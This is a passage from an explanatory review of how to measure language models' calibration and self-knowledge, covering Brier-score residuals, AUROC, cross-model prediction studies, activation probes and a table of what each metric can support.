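They subtracted this from each classifier's actual Brier score and plotted the difference, called the residual. A negative residual means the classifier has a lower, and so better, Brier score than its accuracy predicts. They did the same with the logarithmic score. The residuals made the differences between families easier to see, and these differences were largely consistent with the ECE results.

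The method can be tried on the six Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro with reasoning switched off. In a straight-line fit to the published figures, ECE falls by 0.98 for each unit increase in accuracy. All six residuals are within 0.016 of zero, so accuracy accounts for almost all of the improvement in calibration with size. The largest model has the highest residual, so its calibration is slightly worse than its accuracy predicts.

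The same calculation is harder to interpret for AUROC. AUROC rises by 0.43 for each unit of accuracy, so the regression attributes most of the improvement among the small Qwen3 models to accuracy. But AUROC doesn't rise with accuracy by definition. If larger models became better both at answering the questions and at judging themselves, the regression would remove the improvement in self-judgment along with the improvement in accuracy. It can't separate the two in a single family where accuracy and size rise together.

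A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Suppose three models have accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, and each always states its own accuracy as its confidence. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09. The best line through these points leaves residuals of −0.013, 0.027 and −0.013, so the middle model looks worse than the other two, although all three are perfectly calibrated and none can discriminate. Adding a squared accuracy term to the regression would fix this case, but it requires more than three models, because with only three the curve would pass through every point and leave no residuals to compare.

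Errors in measured accuracy also affect the adjustment, and they are as much of a problem for normalized efficiency measures. In Cacioli's study, the original grader understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, and correcting the grades moved Mistral from first to third of four models.

### Whose success does the confidence predict?

A model can discriminate well just by knowing which tasks are hard for everyone. One test of whether it also knows something about itself is whether its confidence predicts its own success better than it predicts another model's. Another is whether its confidence predicts its success better than another model's forecast does. If there is no difference, the test has not detected any self-knowledge beyond what an outsider has.

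In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data. On 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, average confidence before answering was 46% for A and 41% for B. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. Each model was slightly more confident, by about 6 percentage points, on the questions it answered correctly.

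They also trained each model to predict the other's record. When predicting B's record, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. When predicting A's record, both reached 0.863. Only B predicted its own record better than the other model did, and the difference was small.

Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage in larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each model would answer correctly. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time. However, Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well, which weakens the comparison. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the material.

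#### Confidence in 20 frontier models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026), Moran and Whiting extended the comparison to 20 models and six benchmarks covering factual questions, law, mathematics and scientific code. They asked each model whether it could solve each task and recorded its answer as yes or no.

Two models can agree on which tasks are hard and still give different answers, because one says yes more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that a model says yes when its hidden level of confidence is above its own threshold, and estimated how strongly these confidence levels were correlated between models. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of shared scales that explain many correlations. On factual questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly agreed on which tasks were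 harder, but differed in how hard a task had to be before they said no.

One study looked at tasks where one model said yes and another said no, and checked whether the first was more likely to succeed. It measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is zero when differences in confidence don't predict differences in performance. The average was 0.037 on factual questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

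Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose model B says it can't do any of the tasks, and fails them all. Model A then does better than B on exactly the tasks A solves, so A needs only a general sense of difficulty to get a high τ. When Moran and Whiting compared only pairs of models with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

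On MATH, the signal came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The median τ was 0.129 in those pairs, and there was no significant signal when both models were of the same type. Transcripts show that this was because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. Confidence obtained this way is useful when the extra computation is acceptable, but it doesn't show that a model can predict its success without trying.

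The pattern of confidence shared by the models roughly predicted their performance. On the factual questions, the main confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with the main performance scale. Among tasks on which the models disagreed substantially, the correlation was 0.23. Removing the easiest and hardest tasks accounts for part of this drop, because it leaves less variation to correlate.

In six of seven tests, the average of all the models' answers predicted a model's success better than the model's own repeated answers did, and in the other test the two were almost level. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's answers, sampled 20 times per factual question, predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average across models. Averaging over many models removes noise, though, so the average can predict better even if each model has some private information.

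The main weakness of the study is its yes-or-no format. A model at 95% confidence and one at 60% both answer yes, so an advantage as small as the one Kadavath and colleagues found could easily go undetected.

#### Looking inside the models

A model's internal activations can hold information that its yes-or-no answer leaves out. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations and compared them with probes that used another model's activations on the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

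They then scored only the questions on which the two models' outcomes differed, the reverse of Hager and colleagues' selection. On this subset, a model's own activations did better for factual questions but not for mathematics. In the version of the analysis that included a 32-billion-parameter model, using a model's own activations raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 on two factual datasets. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were 0.022 and 0.015, within the range for the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so there was no sign that the advantage grew with model size.

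These are small gains on a hard test. For Gemma-2-9B on trivia, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 with its own activations and 0.50 with the best alternative. Selecting questions on which the two models' outcomes differ may also exaggerate the gap. If the other model's activations carry information about its own success, that information predicts the wrong outcome for the model being tested. The gap can therefore reflect both models' knowledge of themselves, though both would be evidence of information specific to a model.

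*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models with students on mathematics problems. Probes used a model's activations before it answered to estimate both how hard a problem was for people and how often the model would solve it. The estimates had a rank correlation with the true values of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The probes for the model's success also predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. This shows that the activations hold information beyond what people find hard, but a comparison with other models would be needed to tell whether that information is specific to the model or applies to language models in general.

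The signal also weakened as the model reasoned more. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at low reasoning effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of a more flexible probe fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. On coding tasks, accuracy was 77% to 79% at every effort level, and the simple probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. Much of the decline in mathematics may therefore reflect the type of probe or the change in which problems the model failed.

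*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) reports the most encouraging trend. Models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The study measured how closely these decisions tracked each model's own earlier results, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic, length and human ratings. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, but it was generally higher in newer models. Because the adjustment didn't include other models' results, newer models may have become better at recognizing what is hard for models in general, rather than at assessing themselves.

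### What a comparison should report

No single adjustment works for every score, so a study of scale needs to publish enough detail for readers to see what changed. Srey and colleagues, for example, interpret ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC and a calibration plot that shows uncertainty.

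A reliability diagram shows the success rate at each level of stated confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, replace the usual arbitrary bins with isotonic regression. The method starts with each confidence value separately and merges neighboring values whenever the success rate falls as confidence rises. If a model solves 70% of 20 tasks at one value and 50% of 20 tasks at the next higher value, both get a success rate of 60%. The same fit also splits the Brier score into parts, including miscalibration and discrimination. With few tasks, it overstates both because it uses the same outcomes for fitting and scoring.

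| Item | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One model solves more of the tasks | It assesses itself better |
| Mean confidence, next to accuracy | Overconfidence fell because the model stated lower probabilities, or because it solved more tasks | Its individual probabilities are right |
| Reliability diagram with uncertainty bands | Users can take a stated probability at face value on these tasks | The model knows which tasks it will fail |
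| AUROC with a confidence interval | Confidence ranks successes above failures on this mix of tasks | A model with a higher AUROC knows itself better, if the models solve different tasks |
| Brier score with its three parts | A better score came from calibration, resolution or the base rate | Higher resolution means more self-knowledge |
| Risk–coverage curve | Fewer errors remain when the model keeps a given share of tasks | It is better at choosing which tasks to decline |

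None of these items can show whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. To test that, a study also has to report how well another model predicts the first model's successes and failures.
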